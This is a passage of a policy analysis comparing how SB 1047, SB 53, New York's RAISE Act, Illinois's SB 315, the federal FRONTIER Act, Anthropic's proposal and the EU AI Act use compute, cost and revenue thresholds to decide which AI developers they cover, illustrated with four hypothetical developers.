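Legislators also had to decide who was responsible when one company adapted another's model. In the version that reached the Assembly committee, a model no longer counted as a derivative if it was fine-tuned with more than 25 per cent of its original compute. The committee's amendments replaced this ratio with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. A company whose fine-tuning exceeded the threshold became the developer of a new covered model. Otherwise, the original developer remained responsible for guarding against dangerous modifications.

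The committee doubted that the original developer could do this. It cited OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. A fine-tuner could therefore change a model's behaviour long before becoming legally responsible for it. The committee responded by letting the agency adjust this threshold too.

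In August Wiener added a second condition, that the fine-tuning must cost more than $10 million. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that this condition was meant to protect open-source developers permanently, since no agency could change it. Another amendment made clear that a fine-tuner had to count only its own compute, because earlier developers might have fine-tuned an open model by an unknown amount.

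The new condition probably changed little at 2024 prices. With the chips in the earlier example at $2 an hour, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million, well above $10 million. Its main effect was to limit what regulators could do later. If they found that cheap fine-tuning made models dangerous, they could lower the compute threshold but still could not cover anyone who had spent less than $10 million.

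### Supporters and opponents

Start-ups were divided over SB 1047. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024) reports that Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, and some Californian AI companies feared the bill would stifle innovation. Partners at Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it. But a coalition that included start-ups wrote in support, and the Assembly committee's list of supporters includes small AI companies such as Elicit.

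Open-source developers worried most about the shutdown requirement, because a developer that has published a model's parameters cannot switch off other people's copies. The Chamber of Commerce warned that the requirement would discourage open releases. The Assembly committee responded by limiting it to models and copies that the developer controls. The AI Alliance, a group backed by Meta and IBM, opposed the bill, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, offered to support it if legislators amended it.

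Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known academics in the field, backed the bill. Hinton called it "a very sensible approach" and wanted "legislation with real teeth". Bengio argued that systems above a certain level of capability should undergo proper testing, though the bill's final definition measured capability only through compute and cost.

Anthropic took a middle position among the large developers, offering to support the bill if legislators changed it. Thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* attributes many of the August amendments to the company. The amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division and moved its main powers to an existing agency. They also limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care". Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill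 is on the verge of becoming law* reports that eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote against the bill shortly before the committee adopted these amendments.

The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that the bill favoured existing large models and those built on them, and would lead to fewer new ones. The final text partly supports this, because a company that adapted an existing model could avoid the duties more easily than one that trained its own. But the difference mattered only to companies able to spend $100 million on a training run.

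### The effect on small firms

The final text, which the California Legislature passed at the end of August, applied its main duties to anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or who fine-tuned a covered model above separate thresholds. Using or selling someone else's model did not make a company a developer, and C and D would have had no duties. The text therefore does not support the claim that the bill would have directly burdened small firms in general.

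B, the funded start-up, is the exception. Its training run of 3 × 10^26 operations would cost about $417 million at $2 per chip-hour, and the bill had no exemption based on revenue or number of employees, so B would have had the same duties as A. It would have had to write and publish a safety plan, protect its model from theft, report safety incidents and, from 2026, pay for an outside audit every year. B is small by revenue, at $20 million, and Appenzeller's description of start-ups that spend $100 million on training in their first year suggests that such companies exist. Still, B could pay for an audit from its $2 billion budget.

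The bill might also have affected small firms indirectly, because many start-ups build on open-weight models from large companies, which might have released fewer of them for fear of liability. The August text limited that liability to harms that the developer's own model caused or "materially enabled", and it excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. But a developer would still have had to consider what strangers might do with its model. For small firms, a drop in open-weight releases was a more plausible worry than the cost of audits, though it depended on how large companies would have reacted to the bill, which never took effect.

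The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to check the identity of customers using enough compute to train a covered model. This excluded nearly all small customers, because a cluster at the bill's minimum size of 10^20 operations per second would have to run at full speed for more than 11 days to reach 10^26 operations.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting and might need to act without Congress. He objected mainly to the threshold, writing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous.

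He also complained that the bill applied regardless of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He objected that it imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He wanted an evidence-based framework that could keep pace with the technology.

Wiener replied that Newsom's veto message criticized the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, he also objected on practical grounds that the veto left developers with voluntary commitments that nobody could enforce. thezvi likewise focused on the passage about smaller models, since the bill's opponents had mostly complained that it covered too much.

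Newsom's two objections are compatible if he wanted a law based on use. Such a law could cover a small model used in a hospital and exempt a large one that writes birthday greetings. The law firm Foley (2024) had already contrasted SB 1047 with a Colorado measure that took roughly this approach, regulating AI by business sector or application. A model's use is a better guide than its size to the risk of medical errors or hiring discrimination.

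Regulating how AI is used works less well against the harms SB 1047 was written to prevent. Ari Kagan, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, pointed out at Wiener's town hall that using AI to build a biological weapon was already illegal, and that this would not stop a terrorist group. thezvi argued after the veto that nobody could enforce limits on use once developers had released an unsafe system. A regulator also can't classify a general-purpose model by use before its release, because the same model may write greetings for one person and explain virology to another.

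The point about small models is stronger. SB 1047 would have missed D's biology model, though the federal order covered models of that kind. A later section discusses experiments on whether such models are as dangerous as Newsom feared. If they are, the natural remedy is to add a rule for them, perhaps using the order's 10^23 threshold. Their danger would not justify leaving both small and large models without duties, since it does not make large models safe.

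The final bill required a state agency to update the compute threshold every year from 2027, with the approval of a nine-member board. This partly answers Newsom's complaint about adaptability, though his message does not mention it. But the agency could only change the numbers, and could not replace compute with a better measure or remove the cost conditions.

### The California Report's advice

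That same month, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts to help the state find a better approach. The resulting California Report (Bommasani et al., June 2025) takes no position on any particular bill but devotes a chapter to whom a law should cover. It sorts thresholds into four types.

| Type | Possible measure for AI | Example from another field | When a developer can know |
|---|---|---|---|
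| Developer | Employees or revenue | Employers with up to 10 workers are exempt from some injury records | Before training |
| Cost | Training compute or money | Factories need an air permit above 100 or 250 tons of pollution a year, depending on the industry | Before training, as an estimate |
| Model | Success at finding software vulnerabilities | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | After training |
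| Impact | Commercial users | Large online platforms in Europe face extra duties | After release |

Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to start with the law's purpose. A law meant to protect start-ups can reasonably exempt firms with few employees or little revenue. One meant to prevent misuse should apply based on what a model can do, and one meant to address widespread disruption should apply based on the model's reach. Lawmakers should then check how early a developer can know the figure used as a threshold, whether people agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can verify it.

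Wiener wanted SB 1047 to prevent catastrophes and to spare start-ups. By this standard, the first purpose calls for a test of the model and the second for a test of the company, but he used the same type of threshold, compute and training cost, for both. The $100 million condition added little information, because the cost of a training run depends mostly on its compute. The abandoned exemption for models without dangerous abilities was closer to the type of test that Bommasani and colleagues recommend for preventing misuse, though its timing was wrong.

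They advise against using compute alone because of the efficiency and measurement problems described earlier, and because models for different kinds of data, such as text and video, need very different amounts of it. They see more promise in tests of risk and measures of observed impact. Neither is ready, but government testing institutes and companies' own safety frameworks might supply the missing standards for tests. For now, lawmakers writing a law on misuse must choose between compute, which is a measurable proxy, and a better test that does not yet work reliably.

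The draft report drew more than 60 responses. Respondents who discussed compute thresholds all accepted that these have serious flaws, but some called them necessary while others wanted the report to reject them more firmly. The final version keeps compute as a possible first filter and recommends that lawmakers provide ways to replace the metric itself as well as the number.

Bommasani and colleagues are also wary of general measures of company size, because leading AI developers can have few employees. A California Assembly committee nonetheless amended SB 53, Wiener's next bill, to add a revenue threshold alongside the existing compute threshold.

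## American laws and bills since 2025

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, a year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and New York and Illinois have since adopted the same two thresholds. All three states place light duties on anyone who trains a frontier model and reserve most duties for developers with high revenue. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would override much of these laws and sort developers into three tiers. Anthropic has proposed a lower compute threshold, which David Sacks says would burden start-ups.

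### California's SB 53

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model. The threshold of 10^26 operations includes the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A developer that intends to pass the threshold has to comply from the start of training.

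The model must also be a "foundation model", meaning its developer trained it on broad data, designed it for general output and made it adaptable to many tasks. This condition can exempt a specialised model however much compute was used to train it. For example, a model trained only on protein sequences might fall outside the law even if its training took 10^27 operations.

The $500 million revenue threshold for large frontier developers includes all revenue, including that of affiliates. A supermarket chain with $10 billion in sales would become a large frontier developer as soon as it began training a frontier model, even if it had never sold any AI.

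Legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. A California Assembly committee's version required outside audits from 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, but the final law requires no audits. Legislators also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. However, they broadened the definition of a catastrophic incident. The committee's version covered incidents that killed or seriously injured more than 100 people, and the final law lowered this number to 50. Damage of more than $1 billion also counts.

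The higher revenue threshold affects few companies. At the chip prices used earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million, so a frontier developer with between $100 million and $500 million in revenue probably pays for one with investors' money. The change doesn't affect developer B, whose $20 million in revenue is below both figures.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. Smaller developers only have to list basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions, and don't have to include test results. All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Frontier developers may not mislead the public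 about catastrophic risks or retaliate against safety staff who report those risks.

Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks and reduce them. Their transparency reports must summarise their risk assessments and describe the role of any outside evaluators. They must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their own models internally.

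Enforcement differs even more. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers. If B failed to report an accident, it would break the law without risking this penalty. B's safety staff could still sue it over retaliation.

The protections for staff also apply to reports of catastrophic danger from any foundation model that a frontier developer makes, including one trained with far less than 10^26 operations. This resembles the entity-based approach, because compute determines which companies the rule covers but not which of their models employees may report on.

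The legislature says in the law's opening findings that it wants to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also accepts that those companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, which may require another law. From January 2027, the Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year. It must consider how early and how easily developers can tell whether they are covered, and whether outsiders can check, as the California Report recommended.

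The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would then have to pass. The review is meant to keep the upper tier focused on "well-resourced" developers. B is a problem for that aim because it has raised enough money to spend $2 billion in three years but earns too little to count as large.

### New York's RAISE Act

Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) explains that New York's original RAISE Act bill applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. A model counted as a frontier model if it used more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or if its developer made it by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

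The distillation clause would have stopped a leading laboratory from avoiding the law by releasing a smaller model based on its largest one. It would rarely have affected a small company that distilled someone else's model, because the law would have covered that company only if it had also spent $100 million on compute for frontier models.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. She signed the amended law on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the final version follows California in deciding which models to cover. The amended law replaces the cost tests and the distillation clause with a $500 million revenue threshold.

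B's training run would have cost about $417 million, so the original bill would have treated B as a large developer. Under the amended law, B has only the basic duties, although its model is just as powerful.

Law firms describe the RAISE Act's penalties differently. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives a maximum of $1 million per violation. The Assembly's amending bill, whose text appears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, only large frontier developers face these penalties.

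The same text is stricter than California's in other ways. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, instead of 15 days. Large frontier developers must register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, disclose their main owners and pay a share of the office's costs. Companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out.

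New York also exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities, with no size limit. If one of these institutions trained a model with more than 10^26 operations for research, it would not even have to report accidents, though an accident there could be as harmful as one at a company.

### Illinois's yearly audits

Illinois passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. It was the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The version of the bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California and New York.

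From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor can read the unredacted versions of the developer's published documents, and its report must describe any significant failure to comply. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

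These audits check whether a developer has met its legal duties and followed its own framework. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework is good enough to prevent a catastrophe, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass every year.

Because of the revenue threshold, even a $5 million audit would cost a covered developer no more than 1 per cent of its yearly revenue, whereas it would cost B a quarter.

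| | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold for all duties | 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for most duties | $500 million in the preceding year | Same | Same |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration of large developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit of large developers | No | No | From 2028 |
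| Starting date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the framework and audit duties from 2028 |

Levi and colleagues describe these laws as part of a growing patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a national standard in practice. The laws are closer to a national standard in scope, since a developer that works out its status in one state will usually know it in the other two. But the developer still has to follow different deadlines and procedures, so "patchwork" fits the duties better.

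### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026 with support from both parties. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that he and his colleagues took it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, said the bill recognised that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026).

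The bill keeps the 10^26 threshold and adds two financial tiers. A developer moves up a tier only if it meets both financial conditions, and it must still fulfill the duties of the lower tiers.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published framework, yearly compliance audit, registration and reports on internal use |
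| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

The revenue condition for the middle tier is equivalent to about $17 million a year, one-thirtieth of the states' threshold. Most companies that spend $1 billion on AI will meet this condition, so spending will usually determine which companies are in the tier. But a laboratory that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would remain in the lowest tier unless its affiliates had enough revenue.

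The licensed organisations in the top tier have a more demanding job than Illinois's auditors. They must report at least every six months and decide whether a developer's precautions are adequate, which the bill defines as keeping a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. Middle-tier developers need only an audit of whether they followed their own framework.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill would subject smaller frontier developers to stronger enforcement than California's law does. Any frontier developer that breaks the bill's transparency or reporting rules could owe up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continues. The bill's broader definition of a critical safety incident would also require developers to report the theft of a frontier model's parameters even if nobody had been hurt, whereas California requires a report only if the theft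 leads to death or injury.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary*, the sponsors' explanation, describes another power that does not depend on a developer's finances. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict any frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after finding again that the danger existed.

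The federal bill's definition of an affiliate may leave a gap. California's definition includes companies under direct or indirect control, but the federal one mentions only control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, excludes a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. This is probably a drafting mistake that Congress could easily correct.

#### Thresholds that can only rise

The bill creates a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who must review the thresholds at least every two years. The official can raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but cannot lower them.

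This restriction conflicts with the standard the official must apply. Thresholds are supposed to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, taking account of improvements in training methods and chips. If better methods allowed a developer to build a dangerous model with 3 × 10^25 operations, the standard would require a lower threshold, but only Congress could set one. The official could still exempt models trained with 10^26 operations without Congress if they proved harmless.

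The restriction protects small developers from an agency that wants to expand its authority and makes the law more predictable for investors. It also relies on the legislature to respond quickly if small models become dangerous. SB 1047 would have let a state agency raise or lower the bill's compute thresholds, but not its cost thresholds.

The bill would leave states less room to fill any gap. According to the sponsors' summary, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. The summary lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of such laws. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate how people use AI. The bill would therefore leave most size-neutral state rules in place while moving the main scale-triggered ones to the federal government.

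The FRONTIER Act had made little visible progress by the autumn. In late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a committee to consider it in September. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, he also wanted to add language on containing AI systems, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

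### Anthropic's proposal and Sacks's objection

Anthropic (2026) published its own plan for federal rules in June 2026. The plan covers only developers that make models requiring more than 10^25 operations and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The plan's compute threshold is one-tenth of California's. A developer can meet the financial condition through spending alone, so the plan covers a laboratory with a huge budget and no sales, which the upper tiers of SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would not cover.

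Covered developers would have to test their models for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. They would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months and give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models. The plan has no lighter tier for smaller developers. Anthropic says that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and that lawmakers may then want a threshold based on capabilities.

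In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill from Anthropic. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Sacks wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) describes the disagreement as being about the 10^25 threshold. EconoTimes reported that Sacks renewed his objection on 30 November and put the leading models at roughly 10^27 operations.

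He is right that many start-ups could pass the compute threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, and the price will fall as chips improve. But these start-ups would have duties only if the draft dropped the June plan's financial condition, because a start-up that spent $14 million on training would be far below the required $1 billion in yearly research spending.

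Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft put the June plan's ideas into legislative language but did not include everything the company wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). His reply makes it likely, but not certain, that the draft kept the financial condition.

If the June plan includes the condition, Sacks's objection is weak for start-ups and stronger for established companies behind the frontier. A software company might earn $600 million a year from AI and train a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, one-fiftieth of the compute of a leading model. The plan would give that company the same duties as the largest laboratories. More companies will be in that position as AI revenue grows, which may be part of what Sacks meant by "eventually".

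If the condition is missing, his warning is much more serious. The bill would cover B and might cover C, the companion-app company. C itself used only 10^22 operations, but the model it adapted took 5 × 10^25 to train. If the bill counted the original training as part of C's model, a company with $3 million in revenue would have to meet rules written for the world's leading laboratories.

Mowshowitz, who also wrote the thezvi posts about SB 1047, criticized the draft for the opposite reason. He considered its terms too poor to accept even as a compromise, and thought it a bad sign that Anthropic had offered them as a starting point. Narrowing the bill's scope would not address his objection, which is about what the bill would achieve.

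### The four developers under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act

The table applies California's law and the federal bill to the four imagined developers.

| Developer | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| A: large lab | Large frontier developer, with all duties | Very large frontier developer, with all duties |
| B: funded start-up | Frontier developer, with basic duties and no civil penalties from the Attorney General | Large frontier developer if its revenue over 36 months exceeds $50 million; otherwise basic duties |
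| C: companion-app company | No duties | No duties |
| D: university group | No duties | No duties |

A is in the top tier under both the federal bill and the California law. The main difference is that the federal bill would require a licensed organisation to judge A's precautions, while California has A write its own framework and describe how it uses outside evaluators.

C is exempt even if regulators add the original developer's compute to its own, because the total is about half of 10^26 operations. If C had adapted a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, it would still be exempt in California, which defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26. The FRONTIER Act is less explicit about whether the developer must have used the compute itself. C's two million users make no difference under either measure, but the federal bill would leave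 states free to protect the children among them.

D's model was trained with too little compute to fall under either measure, and a specialised biology model might not count as a foundation model. To cover D, legislators would therefore have to lower the compute threshold and also either change the definition of a covered model or write a separate rule for biology, like the one in President Biden's executive order.

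The two designs differ most in how they treat B. In California, B must publish a basic transparency report when it deploys its model. Selling a preview to a few firms counts as deployment if they put the model to use, but not if they have it mainly to evaluate it. B does not need a safety framework or risk assessments unless its revenue grows 25-fold.

Under the FRONTIER Act, B's $2 billion in spending meets the middle tier's spending condition, so its status depends on its revenue over the last three years. If its revenue was $20 million in each year, the total is $60 million and B needs a published framework and a yearly audit. If its revenue grew from $5 million to $12 million and then $20 million, the total is $37 million and B has only the basic duties. Another year at $25 million would bring the three-year total to $57 million and move B into the middle tier. B could delay this by postponing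 sales, even while training more powerful models.

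## The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers models and systems regardless of their developer's revenue, so Developer B could not avoid its main duties in the EU by keeping its revenue low. The Act, which entered into force in August 2024, combines size-neutral rules on how companies offer and use AI with compute thresholds for general-purpose models. A company's size mainly affects its paperwork and the fines it could face.

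*AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that lawmakers originally built the Act around AI systems and their context of use. When large general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, lawmakers added separate rules for them and used training-compute thresholds to decide which ones to cover.

### Rules for companies of any size

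The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring and, with medical and safety exceptions, using AI to read employees' emotions at work. It sets strict requirements for high-risk uses, including law enforcement, border control and many employment decisions. Providers of high-risk systems, the companies that offer them under their own name, must manage risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight. Chatbots must tell people they are talking to a machine. The European Commission, the EU's executive, says that when it proposed the law, about 85 per cent of AI systems were expected to face no requirements.

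None of these rules has a size threshold. A three-person company that sells software for screening job applicants has the same basic duties as a multinational.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, added two more size-neutral bans. According to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), companies may not offer systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026. They cover systems designed to produce such material and systems that foreseeably produce it because the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states that the precautions should be reasonable for the specific system and in line with the state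 of the art. The provider of a small image generator is therefore not exempt, but may need different safeguards from those of a large platform.

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk requirements for everyone. They now begin in December 2027 for sensitive uses such as employment, and in August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

### Two tiers of general-purpose models

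The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Few companies could apply that definition with confidence, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a simpler test. A model probably qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

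The Commission chose 10^23 because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. Such a model would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach 10^23, by the formula given earlier. The Commission's consultation draft had proposed 10^22, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that several smaller models on its list of examples were unrepresentative, because universities and non-profits had trained them only for research.

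The test is only an indicator, and it can wrongly include or exclude a model. A speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP meets the test because it generates text, but it is not a general-purpose model if it can do little else. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can still qualify if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

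The upper tier covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning risk that comes from the most advanced models and could spread widely through the EU's market or society. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The table combines the guidelines with the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

| | General-purpose model | General-purpose model with systemic risk |
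|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^23 FLOP, as an indicator | 10^25 FLOP, as a rebuttable presumption |
| Other way in | Unusual versatility below the threshold | Designation by the Commission |
| Main duties | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of training data | The same duties, plus testing, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and cybersecurity |
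| Open-source exemption | Partial | None |

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

Unlike SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, the AI Act has no financial condition for its upper tier, which starts at a tenth of their compute threshold. The tier therefore covers start-ups that have raised a lot of money but sold little, as well as established companies well behind the frontier.

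### Contesting the presumption

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, an online copy of the amended law, the provider may argue with the notification that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds these arguments insufficient, the model stays in the upper tier.

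A provider that contests the presumption must still meet the duties until it is notified that its challenge has succeeded. If the challenge fails, the duties will have applied since the model reached the threshold.

California's legislators removed a similar exemption from SB 1047. That exemption relied on developers to certify their own models, whereas in Europe the Commission decides. But the European procedure has a similar timing problem. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers can usually tell that a model will exceed the threshold one to three weeks before the main training run begins. The notification would then be due around the start of training, when there is no finished model to test, so a provider could cite the model's narrow design or purpose but not test results. Erben and colleagues suggest an early notice followed by fuller submissions once training is complete and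 once the model is final.

The Act's definition of systemic risk also affects which arguments can succeed. It depends on "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. David Sacks estimates that the leading models now use about 10^27 operations. A provider that used 2 × 10^25 could plausibly argue that its model is far behind them. This might be true even if the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

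### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also place a general-purpose model in the upper tier when its training took less than 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria. Prighter's *Annex XIII* gives the first four as the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute used, and the kinds of input and output. The Commission must also consider the model's capabilities, including its autonomy and the tools it can use.

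The last two criteria, which concern the model's reach, are its number of registered end-users and its impact on the EU market. The Act presumes that this impact is high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Passing that number does not automatically put a model in the upper tier, because the Commission still has to weigh it with the other criteria. But a cheap model from a small company could attract the Commission's attention through its popularity alone.

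A provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months. The Commission's power to designate models addresses part of Governor Newsom's objection to SB 1047, since regulators can act on a dangerous model below the threshold without waiting for the legislature. But the Commission still has to learn that the model exists and is dangerous, and developers below the threshold have no duty to test for systemic risk.

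It is unclear whether the Commission has used its power to designate models. Article 52 requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets, but its main web page on these duties, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, named no designated model as of April 2026.

### Companies that modify a model

Many European companies adapt existing models instead of training their own. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said companies making only a small modification should not be "unduly burdened". Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, it has to document just its own changes and the new training data, according to the General FAQ.

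A company that does not know how much compute the original developer used can use fixed figures instead, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives these figures as a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

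C, the companion-app company, used 10^22 FLOP to adapt a model trained with 5 × 10^25. C would become a provider of the model if it used a third of the original compute, about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is roughly 1,700 times what it used. If C did not know the original figure, the limit would be about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, still 330 times what it used.

Because the rule is a ratio, the larger the original model, the more compute a company can use to modify it without becoming the provider of the modified model. For A's model, the limit is about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 17 times the threshold for systemic risk. A company that used that much compute to train a new model would have all the upper tier's duties. SB 1047 would have covered such a modification, because its threshold for fine-tuning was fixed at 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

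The ratio is also a poor measure of how much a model has changed. As California's legislators heard, fine-tuning on as few as 50 to 100 examples can start to alter a model's behaviour. One alternative is to test the behaviour directly. The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's research service, published a study of that approach in October 2025, in a collection of six by outside experts. A behavioural test would come closer to the real concern, but a small company would find it harder than comparing two compute figures.

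The guidelines are stricter about smaller versions of large models. According to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, developers must count the compute used for the original model when they distil or compress it. This rule resembles the distillation clause that New York removed from its RAISE Act.

### Relief for small and mid-sized companies

The Act gives special treatment to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which have fewer than 250 employees and either up to €50 million in yearly revenue or up to €43 million in assets. The Omnibus extended some of this treatment to small mid-cap enterprises, which have fewer than 750 employees and either up to €150 million in revenue or up to €129 million in assets.

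| Relief | SMEs | Small mid-caps |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified technical documents for high-risk systems | Yes | Yes, added by the Omnibus |
| Quality-management procedures in proportion to size | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified versions of some of those procedures | Yes, if they have no partner or linked companies | No |
| Priority access to the planned EU-level regulatory sandbox | Yes | Yes |
| Lower maximum fines | For all violations | Not for prohibited practices |

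A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which companies develop and test AI under an authority's supervision before releasing it. EU countries must have at least one in operation by August 2027.

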